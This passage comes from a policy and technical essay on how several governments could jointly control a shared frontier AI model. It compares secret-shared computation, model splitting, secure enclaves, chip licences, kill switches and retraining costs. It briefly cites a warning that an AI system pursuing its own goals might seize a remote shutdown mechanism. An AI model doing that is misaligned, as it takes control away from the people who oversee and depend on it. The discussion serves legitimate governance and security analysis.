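The 80 ms figure is not pessimistic for these nine states. Only five of them are in Europe or North America, so any group of six must include at least one of Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre. London and Tokyo are about 9,600 km apart, so a round trip between them takes at least 96 ms even through a straight cable. Real connections are slower. Tang and colleagues measured a latency of almost 35 ms between Southern California and Seattle, where a straight fibre would allow a round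 trip in about 15 ms.

### Shortening the wait

The founders could move their machines closer together without putting them all in one country, though this would weaken security. Suppose that Britain, the Netherlands and Germany each hosted three of the nine machines. A host that seized every machine on its territory would have only three of the six shares needed to rebuild the model, and the other six machines could carry on without it. With a round trip of 10 ms, the estimated wait would fall from ten minutes to 74 seconds per token. But any two hosts acting together could take six shares and rebuild the model, so two governments could do what the rule was meant to reserve for six.

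Another approach is to make fewer passes. In speculative decoding, a small ordinary model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. If an average of five guesses per pass were right, the wait per token would fall to about two minutes. The small model needs the text in readable form, so the user would have to run it privately.

Better protocols could also reduce the number of rounds per layer, but even one round per layer would mean a wait of 6.4 seconds per token at 80 ms per round. Getting below that requires a method in which the number of messages doesn't grow with the number of layers. With homomorphic encryption, it doesn't, and distance would add perhaps a tenth of a second to each decryption. Most of the delay would instead come from computation in the data centre. A single query to a 70-billion-parameter model with encrypted weights might take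 40 hours per token if both Das and colleagues' projection and the tenfold penalty are right. Better chips and algorithms could shorten that computation, whereas the speed of light limits how quickly messages can travel between states. Homomorphic encryption is slower today, but over several decades it therefore looks like the better prospect for states that are far apart.

### Questions that could wait

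At ten minutes per token, a 500-token answer (a little under 400 words) would take three and a half days. Governments wait longer than that for many kinds of advice, so the founders might accept the delay for a joint assessment of a pandemic pathogen, or for tests of the model before they vote on its release.

Questions with short answers suit the method best. The model processes the whole prompt in one pass, so a long document adds a good deal of traffic but few extra rounds. A "yes" or "no" answer takes about ten minutes, whether the question is one line or fifty pages. The prompt filter has the same advantage, since it gives only "allow" or "refuse", and it could be a much smaller model. A filter the size of BERT-base would add about a minute and a half to the wait.

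A service for the public is out of reach, mainly because every query adds network traffic. Das and colleagues project that PUMA would need 21 GB of traffic per token for a model with 70 billion parameters. At that rate, a 10-gigabit line could handle one token every 17 seconds, and a hundred such lines could handle about six tokens per second, roughly the speed at which one person reads. Distance is a smaller obstacle, because thousands of queries can go through the same rounds of communication together and share the delay.

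Secure computation is even less suited to agents, because each step depends on the one before and the delays add up. An agent that writes a million tokens on a software project would spend 19 years waiting for messages. Speculative decoding with five correct guesses per pass would reduce this to about four years. Any member that wanted to automate research or run a cyber defence would have to use an unprotected model.

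Training also involves long sequences of dependent steps. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, each with a forward pass and a backward pass that takes no more rounds than the forward pass. The waiting alone would take nearly four years, and at least six governments would have to stay connected throughout.

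## Giving each state different layers of the model

Secure computation is slow for distant states mainly because their machines have to exchange messages dozens of times in every layer. Model splitting, which Martic and colleagues proposed, gives each state different layers and reduces this to one message per state. If one state disconnects, the others can try to retrain the layers they lack, so the strength of the veto depends on how much that retraining would cost.

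### A ring of four states

Suppose Britain, Germany, Japan and Australia each hold 20 layers of an 80-layer model. Britain runs the prompt through its layers and sends the result to Germany. Germany and Japan each do the same and send their results on to the next state. Australia runs the last layers, chooses the next token and sends it to Britain, which starts again. Each token takes four messages. At 80 ms per message, that adds 0.32 seconds per token, compared with almost ten minutes in the estimate for MPC. The messages would add less than three minutes to a 500-token answer and less than four days to the work of an agent that writes a million tokens.

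The 80 ms figure is plausible but may be a little low for countries this far apart. *DeServe* (2025) reports that a packet takes around 60 ms to cross the United States. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) gives about 120 ms for sending one intermediate result of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM between two distant computer clusters. Four hops of that length would take 480 ms. Splitting the model adds little computing time, because the layers take no longer to run at four sites than at one. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) reports that Petals, a system that splits models in this way across computers on the internet, has reached 6 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model.

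The messages are also small. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) puts the traffic between neighbouring computers at roughly 100 kilobytes, which an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second line carries in 8 ms. By comparison, MPC would need gigabytes for every token.

Speculative decoding also helps here. If the small model proposes *K* tokens and the large one accepts a fraction *p* of them, each trip round the ring yields 1 + *pK* tokens. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) found that the best *K* rose from 7 on a local network to 10 when each hop took 100 ms. With ten tokens proposed and half of them accepted, the four states would produce six tokens per trip, and the wait would fall to about 0.05 seconds per token, which is fast enough for a conversation.

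Distance still wastes computing power, because each state's chips sit idle until work reaches them. *DeServe* reports that splitting a model between machines across the United States cut total output by 58%. The states could recover some of the lost output by processing many queries at once.

### What missing layers cost to replace

Martic and colleagues at DeepMind called the attacker's task model completion. The attacker has part of a trained model, along with all the training data or a simulator of the game that the model plays, and wants to regain the original performance. The group measured the hardness of this task as the computation needed to retrain the model to a chosen level of performance by the fastest known method, divided by the computation needed to train the original. A hardness of 0.4 means that retraining takes 40% of the original computation, and a hardness of 1 means that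 having some of the layers saves the attacker no computation.

The group tested two image classifiers (AlexNet and ResNet50) and three game-playing agents (A3C, Rainbow and IMPALA). In many settings, full recovery took about 40% as much training as the original model, and partial recovery often took far less. The type of the missing parameters and their position in the network mattered much more than their number. The game-playing agents were harder to complete because the attacker had no record of how the trained agent had played.

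These figures are upper bounds, because an attacker could repeat what the group did, and a faster retraining method would lower them. Martic and colleagues concluded only that splitting might work in some settings where training is very expensive. The lower figures for partial recovery apply if a government would accept a slightly worse model.

None of the five systems was a language model. Some newer evidence comes from research on pruning, in which engineers remove layers to make a model smaller and cheaper to run. *No Free Swap* (2026) removed one of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 23.5 to 24.2. After brief additional training of both the full and pruned versions, the gap was 0.3 points with one layer missing and 1.7 points with three missing. Transformers can still work without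 a layer because each layer adds a correction to its input and passes on the sum, so later layers still receive a usable signal when one is removed.

Larger gaps are much harder to repair cheaply. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) reports tests of three methods that removed seven of the 28 layers of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, and patched what was left. The average score on five multiple-choice tests fell from 60% to between 44% and 46%. Guessing would score about 35%, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over chance. Pruning methods also try to remove the layers that a model can best spare, whereas the founders would not divide their model that way. But these repairs were deliberately cheap, and a government could spend far more.

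The position of the missing layers matters in language models too. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (2024) considers a company that gives customers most of a model and keeps a few layers inside protected hardware. In tests on five models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, withholding early layers protected the model better than withholding the same number of late ones. Customers in those tests could query the working model. The remaining founders could not do so after a member disconnected, though they might have saved earlier answers. If the result carries over to the ring, Britain's veto would be stronger than Australia's even though each state has 20 layers, so the states would have good reason to negotiate over who gets the early layers.

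### Copies of layers and the six-of-nine rule

A six-of-nine rule is possible only if several states have copies of the same layers. Any group of five states must lack some block of the model. Two different groups can't lack the same block, because together they include at least six states, which must have the whole model between them. As with Shamir's padlocks, this takes 126 blocks, one for each group of five. The four states outside each group hold the block it lacks, so each state has 56 blocks. An 80-layer model doesn't have enough layers, so engineers would have to split individual layers too.

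In the table, the 126 blocks are equal in size, and the last column gives the figures for a plain division into nine parts.

| States that collude | Blocks they lack (of 126) | Part of the model they lack | Part they lack without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 56% | 89% |
| 2 | 35 | 28% | 78% |
| 3 | 15 | 12% | 67% |
| 4 | 5 | 4% | 56% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.8% | 44% |

Five colluding states would have more than 99% of the model. The Qwen3-8B test, in which one of 36 layers was missing, suggests that they could run it with hardly any loss. Under secret sharing, five states would have no information about the weights.

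The project would probably struggle to choose the blocks so that each missing one was hard to replace. Every group of five states lacks a different block, so all 126 would have to be critical, and few models are likely to have that many essential parts. Choosing blocks by position might still help somewhat, because position mattered more than size in the DeepMind result. Making some blocks larger wouldn't help, because others would have to be smaller and the average group would still lack less than 1% of the model. The copies also add hops between states. If each block went to a different state from the one before, a single token would take 126 messages, or about ten seconds.

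A member's veto is stronger if no other member has a copy of its layers. Losing the only copy does less permanent harm than losing key shares, because the other members can pay to retrain the missing layers. This lets them restore the model after a data centre fire, but it also lets them get around a veto if a member leaves and takes its layers.

### Layers that change every 30 seconds

Pluralis Research returned to model splitting for commercial reasons. In *A Third Path*, its founder writes that he wants anyone to be able to take part in developing large models. People who lend their computers to such a project need a way to recover their costs, and they can't charge for access if one participant can obtain the full weights. Long and colleagues worry about a participant that leaves and rejoins under new names until it has collected every part. They propose to keep changing the parts, so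 that pieces from different times don't fit together.

The method relies on matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose one state's part ends with the matrix V, whose rows are (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the next state's part begins with U, whose rows are (2, 1) and (1, 1). If the first state multiplies the list (1, 1) by V, it gets (1 × 1 + 1 × 3, 1 × 2 + 1 × 1), which is (4, 3). It sends (4, 3) to the second state, which multiplies it by U and gets (11, 7).

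The first state now picks a random matrix T that has an inverse, T⁻¹, which undoes its effect. Suppose T has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that T⁻¹ has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The first state replaces V with VT, the second replaces U with T⁻¹U, and both discard T. The result stays the same because

(VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU.

A while later they repeat the procedure with another random matrix, whose rows are (2, 1) and (1, 1).

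| Moment | First state's matrix (rows) | Message | Second state's matrix (rows) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 2), (3, 1) | (4, 3) | (2, 1), (1, 1) | (11, 7) |
| After one change | (1, 3), (3, 4) | (4, 7) | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (11, 7) |
| After two changes | (5, 4), (10, 7) | (15, 11) | (0, −1), (1, 2) | (11, 7) |
| Pieces from different times | (1, 3), (3, 4) | (4, 7) | (0, −1), (1, 2) | (7, 10) |

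In the last row, a thief has combined the first state's matrix after one change with the second state's matrix after two. The answer is wrong, and the thief can't correct it without knowing the random matrix used in the second change. The mismatch is worse in a transformer, because the changes at both borders of a state's part affect its weights.

Changing the matrices every 30 seconds adds about 3% to the running time, 0.1% to the traffic and 10% to GPU memory use. Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to two language models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, and found no meaningful loss of quality. At that rate, 10,000 changes take three and a half days. Rounding errors build up in the less precise number formats that operators normally use, so the system keeps a more precise copy of the weights on disk and applies each change to that copy.

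Long and colleagues, who presented the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, also tested how useful a full set of mismatched parts would be. They assembled the 1-billion-parameter model from layers taken at different times, and at first it predicted text no better than a model with random weights. Retraining it to a reasonable standard took about 60% of the computation needed to reach that standard from scratch. Their measure, the excludability ratio, is essentially DeepMind's hardness under another name, and the same caution applies. They describe the ratio as not falling below 0.6, but a better recovery method could lower it. They also identify circumstances in which recovery would take almost no computation, but consider these impractical and easy to prevent. All the experiments were simulations on a single machine.

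### Training without a complete copy

The method also works during training, which may be its most useful feature for a group of governments. A shared key can't protect against a copy that the developer made before encrypting the weights. If the states train the model in separate parts from the beginning, no developer ever has a complete copy.

Long and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, on 1.9 billion tokens. With the kind of random matrix they recommend, the final error was within 0.01 of the normal result at every size, and training took 1.6% longer.

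In the four-state ring, distance would hardly delay training. Each step's forward and backward passes need six messages in total, so 100,000 steps would involve about 13 hours of waiting. The volume of data matters more, because each step processes many tokens together. If a step covered 4 million tokens, with 8,192 two-byte numbers for each (as in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models), every border would carry about 66 GB in each direction. A 10-gigabit line would take 52 seconds to send that much, or two months over the whole run if data moved both ways at once. Governments could afford faster lines. The greater obstacle is probably that each state would need its own large data centre, whereas Forethought's proposal puts half of the computing capacity in the United States.

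### A participant with half the computers

Long and colleagues offer an economic guarantee, which is weaker than a cryptographic one. They consider the model safe if rebuilding it costs more than any participant can pay, and they think a ratio above 0.1 would probably be enough against individuals and groups of volunteers. But a government that could pay for 60% of a training run could often pay for all of it, so lacking a matching set of parts would not stop it. The parts it had collected would save it 40% of the cost and some time. The value of the delay depends on how quickly a state can train a substitute.

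The design also assumes that any attacker controls only a small fraction of the computers. The network assigns parts of the model to computers at random, and a participant needs every part within three consecutive changes to assemble a working copy. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of this happening as (*T* − 2)(3*pR*)ˢ, where *p* is the participant's fraction of the computers, *R* the number of copies of each part, *S* the number of parts and *T* the number of changes. If the model had nine parts with one copy of each, and changes happened every 30 seconds, a participant with 1% of the computers would have about a one in 50 million chance over a year.

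With half of the computers, the same participant would succeed within minutes. The short formula doesn't hold for a fraction this large, but the full version gives a 30% chance of success for each set of three changes. Governments would presumably assign the parts by treaty rather than by lot, so the exact figure wouldn't apply, but the risk would still depend on who physically controls the computers. If several founders rented space for their machines in American data centres, the United States could take all of those parts on the same day, and they would fit together because they were taken at the same moment.

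Changing the layers protects against slow theft, much as refreshing protects key shares. A spy who copied Germany's layers in January and Japan's in June would have pieces that don't match. This protection depends on the states discarding the random matrices after each change, which they can't prove they have done. Changing the layers doesn't make a missing part harder to replace. Three states in the ring that still have their current layers would have matching weights and a quarter of the model to replace, which is the task that DeepMind studied.

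Pluralis also has nearly the opposite aim from a government that wants a veto. Its network keeps several copies of each part so the model keeps running when participants leave. Long (2024), in *Position Paper*, used the term "No-Off Problem" for the difficulty of stopping a model that no single party controls, though he argued that decentralised development would reduce the risks of advanced AI overall. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can inspect or disable the weights of such a model, which rules out some safety evaluations. Founders who wanted to examine the complete weights before a vote would have to assemble them somewhere, which would create the copy they had tried to avoid.

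### Reading and altering what passes through

Under MPC the founders can't see one another's prompts, but in a split model the state with the first layers receives the prompt itself, and the state with the last layers chooses every word of the answer. The states in between receive only lists of numbers, but they may be able to recover the text from these. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) found that someone with access to a language model's weights can often reconstruct a short query exactly from the output of the last layer, and recommends treating that output as no less sensitive than the text. A state in the middle of the ring lacks the other states' weights, which should make reconstruction harder, but a defence ministry would be unwise to rely on this.

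The lack of secrecy makes a selective veto easier. A state that can read a query can refuse it and let others through, without the filters that MPC would require. But only the states holding the first and last layers could do this reliably, so which states could supervise the others would depend on the order of the layers.

A dishonest holder could also change the model's answers by sending false numbers or retraining its own layers, perhaps so that the model gave one member worse advice. Long and colleagues assume that the network has some way to verify each participant's work. Without one, the other states would have to repeat the calculation to detect a false result, but they don't have the layers to do that.

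### Secret-sharing only part of the model

One compromise is to keep most of the model in usable form and run only a crucial part under MPC. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes this for a system that reasons by explicit logical steps. The component that chooses the next step would exist only as secret shares across the network, while most of the reasoning would run normally. He concedes that an attacker could still train an imitation by watching the outputs, and that a coalition with enough shares could misuse the system. He says the mathematics is just getting started, and he gives no measurements.

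Applying the idea to a transformer would remove the weakness that copies create. Every founder could have most of the layers, and the rest would be secret-shared among all nine so that any six could reconstruct them. Any five colluding states would then lack all of the protected layers, whereas with copies they would lack less than 1% of the model.

The founders would have to decide how many layers to protect. At 93 rounds per layer and 80 ms per round, each protected layer adds about 7.4 seconds per token. Protecting one layer of 80 would keep the model usable for short answers, but the pruning results suggest that colluding states could do without that layer. Protecting 20 layers would leave them a gap that is much harder to repair, but each token would take about two and a half minutes.

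## Enforcing joint consent in hardware

Secure enclaves avoid the messages between countries that make secret-shared models slow. An enclave is a protected part of a processor, designed to keep code and data hidden from the machine's operator. The weights stay encrypted outside the enclave, and the founders release the key only to enclaves running software they have approved. The whole model can then run in one data centre at close to normal speed, but its secrecy depends on the chips.

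OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* explains the principle. The manufacturer puts a private key inside each chip, and in theory nobody can extract it without breaking the chip. Others can therefore encrypt data that only that chip can decrypt. OpenMined, the non-profit that develops the privacy software PySyft, suggests that a company could share control of a model with a national regulator and an ethics committee, and the enclave would permit a use only if two of the three approved. A six-of-nine rule for governments would work the same way.

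### From agreed code to an expiring key

The founders first agree on the exact program that will run the model, including who may query it, what it records and when it must delete the key. Each government builds the program from its source code and calculates a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. If all nine get the same hash, they have approved the same program.

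The operator loads this program into an enclave, and the hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of the software it is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a machine that needs two attestations, one for the software on its Intel processor and one for its Nvidia GPUs. Each founder checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers and that the hash is the approved one. The attestation should also contain a public key that the enclave has just generated, and a random number that the founder has just chosen, without which the operator could send an old attestation.

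Founders that consent then use their shares to help decrypt the model's AES key, as in ordinary threshold decryption. Anyone who collected six of their contributions could recover the key, so each founder encrypts its contribution with the enclave's public key before sending it. Once six arrive, the enclave combines them to recover the AES key and decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

Users can check the same attestation before sending prompts, which they encrypt so that only the enclave can read them. The founders' machines take no part in the passes, so the distance between countries doesn't slow the model. The approved program can also include a prompt filter like the one suggested for MPC, but in an enclave the filter runs at ordinary speed.

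The host can still observe the encrypted traffic. Zhou and colleagues cite an attack that reads encrypted answers from packet lengths, so the program should pad its answers to standard lengths.

Finally, the program deletes the key and the weights when the founders' consent expires. Expiry should not depend on a clock that the host controls, so the founders could approve a fixed number of tokens and have the program count them. If the operator restarts the machine, the program loses both the count and the key, and has to get the key from six founders again. A host state that seized the building could go on using the model until the allowance ran out. A smaller allowance would shorten that time, but the founders would have to renew it more often.

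This rule lets any four founders stop a model that is already in service, as long as nobody has copied the weights out of the enclave. They could not do that with a plain shared key. The rule also makes maintenance harder, because every software update changes the hash. If engineers find a security flaw, six governments have to approve the corrected program, and until they do, the project must either run the flawed version or stop the model.

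### Speed inside an enclave

Inside the chip, the model does ordinary arithmetic on unencrypted numbers. Most of the extra work comes from encrypting data and commands as they move between chips. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, measured the extra work by running the same models with and without the protection.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a larger effect on an older chip, in tests at Mozilla. Requests took 21% longer with a small model and 27% longer with a larger one. The paper gives the differences in throughput as 17.7% and 21.1%, but these are percentages of the slower speed. As percentages of normal speed, the losses are 15% and 17.5%.

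| Test | Chips | Parameters | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7 billion | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 30 billion | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 | 8 billion | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Four B200s | 229 billion | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Eight B200s | 229 billion | About 3% |
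| Asad and Grunseid, training | Eight B200s | 41 and 43 billion | 10–13% |

The software makes so much difference because each command it sends to a B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer when the protection is on. A test program that sent about 181 commands per step took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the commands once and replayed them as a single unit, the program took only 4% longer with the protection than without it.

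Traffic between chips causes a separate slowdown, which is why the largest model lost more speed on eight chips than on four. Queries with long prompts and short answers can also lose 30 to 40% of their speed, although they suit MPC best. Even a 40% loss is tiny compared with the 1,000- to 100,000-fold slowdown that Das and colleagues found for cryptographic methods.

The training result may matter more to the founders than the inference results, because if training ran inside enclaves from the start, the developer could not keep a usable copy made before the weights were encrypted. But Asad and Grunseid trained fairly small models on one machine, while a frontier training run uses thousands of chips across many machines. They did not measure traffic between machines, which they expect to be harder to protect.

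Very large models have the same problem when they run. A trillion-parameter model needs 2 TB of memory and eight B200s have about 1.5 TB, so the project would have to compress the model or spread it over several machines.

Neither team tested whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assume it does, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, which checks software as a machine starts up.

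### A trial with Anthropic and the UK institute

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial of joint approval that OpenMined ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The trial simulated a case where a company wants to keep its model secret and a government wants to keep its test questions secret. GPT-2, an open model, stood in for Anthropic's own, and five rows from the biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

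The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on a machine with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. Each organisation provided an invented version of its material, so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing the real model or questions. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the program, along with rules for its inputs, its outputs and how it could run. They could also check the enclave's attestation. Their systems sent the encrypted model and questions to the enclave only after both had approved everything, which in effect applied a two-of-two rule to a single computation. The enclave then ran the program, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

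The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everybody on the same call. Sending the material, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Preparing and approving the computation took the rest. Nine governments would not have to repeat these steps for every query, because they would approve a program once and then let it run. But they would have to review much more code, including the operating system, the chip drivers and the software that serves the model. They might also need to review patches to that software, since Asad and Grunseid got their best results with a patched version.

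Participants complained that the process exposed them to too much technical detail. They wanted something as simple as the padlock icon that shows a web connection is secure. That might satisfy a company, but a government relying on an icon would have to trust whoever wrote the software behind it.

The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues warn that larger groups of chips might leak information through the timing of their messages. Nvidia's GPU enclave was also still in public beta at the time. The team was studying how organisations approve a computation together, so the trial provides no evidence that an enclave could withstand a hostile host.

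### Licences that chips must renew

A chip licence applies to any model the chip runs, whereas threshold key release controls one model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip with a small extra processor that holds a signed certificate. A regulator would renew the certificate periodically, and the chip would slow down or stop if the certificate expired.

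They also discuss chips that start a job only after several parties have signed it. They compare this to permissive action links, which keep a nuclear weapon locked until more than one authorised person acts. They consider this kind of control speculative and think it might be justified only in extreme cases.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested a simple version in *d/acc* (January 2025). Every industrial AI chip would need new signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work on all chips, so the signers could not keep one country's chips running while stopping the rest. Chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a shared public record, so that the signers could not easily give them to a favoured user in secret.

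Buterin wanted to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if AI became dangerous. An all-or-nothing rule suits that purpose because it makes it hard to exempt armies. It suits the nine-member project less well because, if the United States seized the data centres, the other founders could stop its chips only by stopping their own, and a defector might doubt that they would.

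Requiring all three signatures also makes the system fragile. If each body had an independent 95% chance of signing on time, the chips would stop in about seven weeks a year. If the rule instead required signatures from any six of nine equally reliable bodies, the chips would stop about once in 30 years.

The chip enclosures that Petrie and colleagues propose could enforce more selective rules, such as requiring several states to approve a large training run while leaving other work alone, or stopping a chip that cannot confirm it is near a trusted landmark. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the controls into new chips, adding them to existing ones, and changing only the firmware or software.

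None of this is ready to install. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls the enclosures conceptual and recommends parallel work on simpler measures, such as offline licences. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

A working system would also create new dangers. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or an AI system pursuing its own goals, might take over a remote shutdown mechanism and use it to disable computers that people depend on, and that a veto gives a lot of power to everyone who holds one. Buterin regards his scheme as a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

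### Kill switches and nationally owned chips

Forethought proposes spreading the project's data centres across the nine founding members and giving all their leaders access to the kill switches.

The proposal does not explain how many leaders would have to act together. If any one of them could use the switches alone, each founder would have a veto, but accidents would be more likely. If each founder had a 1% chance per year of shutting the project down by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown in a year would be 8.6%. If six had to agree to a shutdown, any four could refuse and keep the data centres running after the United States had seized them.

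A renewable licence reverses this default. Six founders must sign to keep the chips running, so any four can stop them by refusing. A government that hosts the chips can disable an ordinary remote switch by cutting the cable that carries its signal. Cutting the cable doesn't stop a licence from expiring, and the host can't renew it without the other founders' signatures. The kill switches would therefore be more reliable as short licences.

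Switches that stop the chips do nothing about weights that someone has already copied, so the project would need to encrypt the weights as well.

In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the forum edition of his note, MacAskill (2026) concedes that plausibly "the US wouldn't stand for this". He offers a milder variant, credited to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the GPUs and could destroy its share at any time if it thought others were breaking the agreement.

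How much this would restrain the United States depends on who owns the chips on American soil. Suppose the United States hosted 50% of the project's chips but owned only 35%. After a seizure, the other founders could destroy the 15% they owned there, and the United States would lose 30% of the computing power it had taken. But if it owned every chip it hosted, the others could destroy only chips in their own countries, which it had not seized. Even in the first case, the United States could keep running the model at a reduced scale.

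The founders might also hesitate to use this power because it would destroy their own property and could not be undone if they had misread the situation. A threat to let a licence lapse would be more credible, since they could renew it a week later.

### The manufacturer and its government

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip's manufacturer, which uses its root key to certify that the chip is genuine. If a manufacturer certified a fake chip, an ordinary computer could pass all the founders' checks and receive the key to the weights.

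Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies. The US government might be able to order one of them to issue a false certificate and forbid it from telling anyone. This is a serious weakness in a system meant to restrain the United States. A higher threshold would not help, because all nine founders would be relying on the same false certificate.

Trask and colleagues point out that anyone can run the service that checks attestations, so the founders could run their own instead of using Nvidia's or Microsoft's. It would still have to check the signatures against the manufacturers' keys. If inspectors recorded the public key of every chip at installation, the founders could reject any other chip. They would still have to trust that the manufacturer had not kept a copy of a chip's private key or hidden a weakness in the design.

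Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open to inspection and all parties to monitor the supply chain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers building trust in existing designs, collaborating on a new one, and using redundant or adversarial designs. The founders might, for instance, require attestations from two chips made in countries that distrust each other, so that a forger would need help from both. Today's machines combine processors and GPUs from different companies, but this adds little protection when the same government has authority over both companies.

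The other founders could reasonably demand a role in design and production, and the four in the chip supply chain have some bargaining power. But a new design would probably take years, and the project might want to start sooner.

### The state that has the machines

The host state is a threat even if the manufacturer is honest. Researchers with physical access to the machines have already defeated current enclaves.

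A host that wants the weights needs to defeat only the machine or few machines running one copy of the model. It can then run the model on any suitable chips it owns. A host that wants to keep ten thousand chips running without a licence has to defeat the controls on nearly all of them, unless it finds a flaw they share. Hardware controls are therefore probably better at slowing a defector than at keeping a secret from it. Licences could also limit the value of stolen weights, but only if the host had few unlicensed chips, and the United States has a great many.

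Tamper detection is meant to make even a single theft difficult. In Petrie and colleagues' design, an attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the secrets on both processors, including the key that signs attestations. It could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. They would keep this mechanism separate from the other controls so that nobody, including the founders, could use it as a remote kill switch. Governments would have to attack sample enclosures themselves before relying on them, and repeat the tests as attack methods improved.

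Inspectors on site could watch for engineers removing or opening machines, as long as the host let them stay. If the host expelled them, the other founders would have a clear warning and could refuse to renew the key. The warning would help only if the current key expired before the host extracted the weights, so with inspectors present, a key that lasted a day would give much better protection than one that lasted three months.

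The project could also put the machines in a neutral country outside the group. That country would have physical possession of them, so the founders would have to judge whether it was less likely or less able than a member to attack the enclaves. A small state might lack the expertise to open them, but it might also be unable to keep out a larger state that had that expertise. The project would also have to give up the American half of its data centres, which MacAskill included partly because electricity is cheaper there and to make the project acceptable to the United States.

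## Retraining and substitute models

Every lock described so far protects one set of weights, and none of them stops a government from using a different model that is just as good. A government that can't open the project's file could train the model again, switch to a model that somebody else has trained, or use the shared model's past answers to train an imitation. (A copy kept from before the encryption would be quicker than any of these, and a state that already had most of the layers would have less to retrain.)

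The veto is effective only until the quickest alternative becomes available. If retraining takes four months but a rival releases an equally good model after two, the veto gains the founders only two months, however strong their cryptography is.

### Training the model again

The original developer can retrain fastest. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, notes that each new generation of models usually takes several training runs, many experiments and some failed approaches. When retraining, the same staff already have the data and know what works, so they need only repeat the final run. If that run took 100 days, the same computers could repeat it in another 100.

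Retraining also gets cheaper the longer the veto lasts, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Woodward and Rogoyski's paper on national AI capability, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), uses an earlier estimate that the computation needed halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a factor of about six. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computation *F*:

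C = k log F + b

Here *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of training methods. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, *k* averaged 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or 5.9.

That figure is very uncertain, mainly because *k* is. Taking one Llama generation at a time gives central estimates of *k* from 4 to 20, and the full range is 1 (no gain) to 50. The table shows what a run that costs $1 billion today would cost after vetoes of different lengths if chip prices stayed the same.

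| Length of veto | Cost at 3 times a year | Cost at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $690 million | $550 million |
| 1 year | $330 million | $170 million |
| 2 years | $110 million | $28 million |

With the extremes of Ho and colleagues' range, the cost after one year could be anything from $20 million to the original $1 billion.

A billion dollars is close to the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for the leading training run of 2026, but they expected the leading run of 2027 to cost $2.8 billion. So a government that waited a year and rebuilt the vetoed model cheaply would have what Woodward and Rogoyski call "last year's model". That might be enough to monitor its own citizens, but it wouldn't keep the country ahead of its rivals.

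### Models that others have trained

Unless training outside the project is banned, the United States might not need to retrain, since several American companies have models of similar quality. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another on their scale. The frontier advances by 0.55 units a year on that scale, so the tenth-best model was about four months behind the best.

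Other governments can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI, found that open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three in an earlier analysis.

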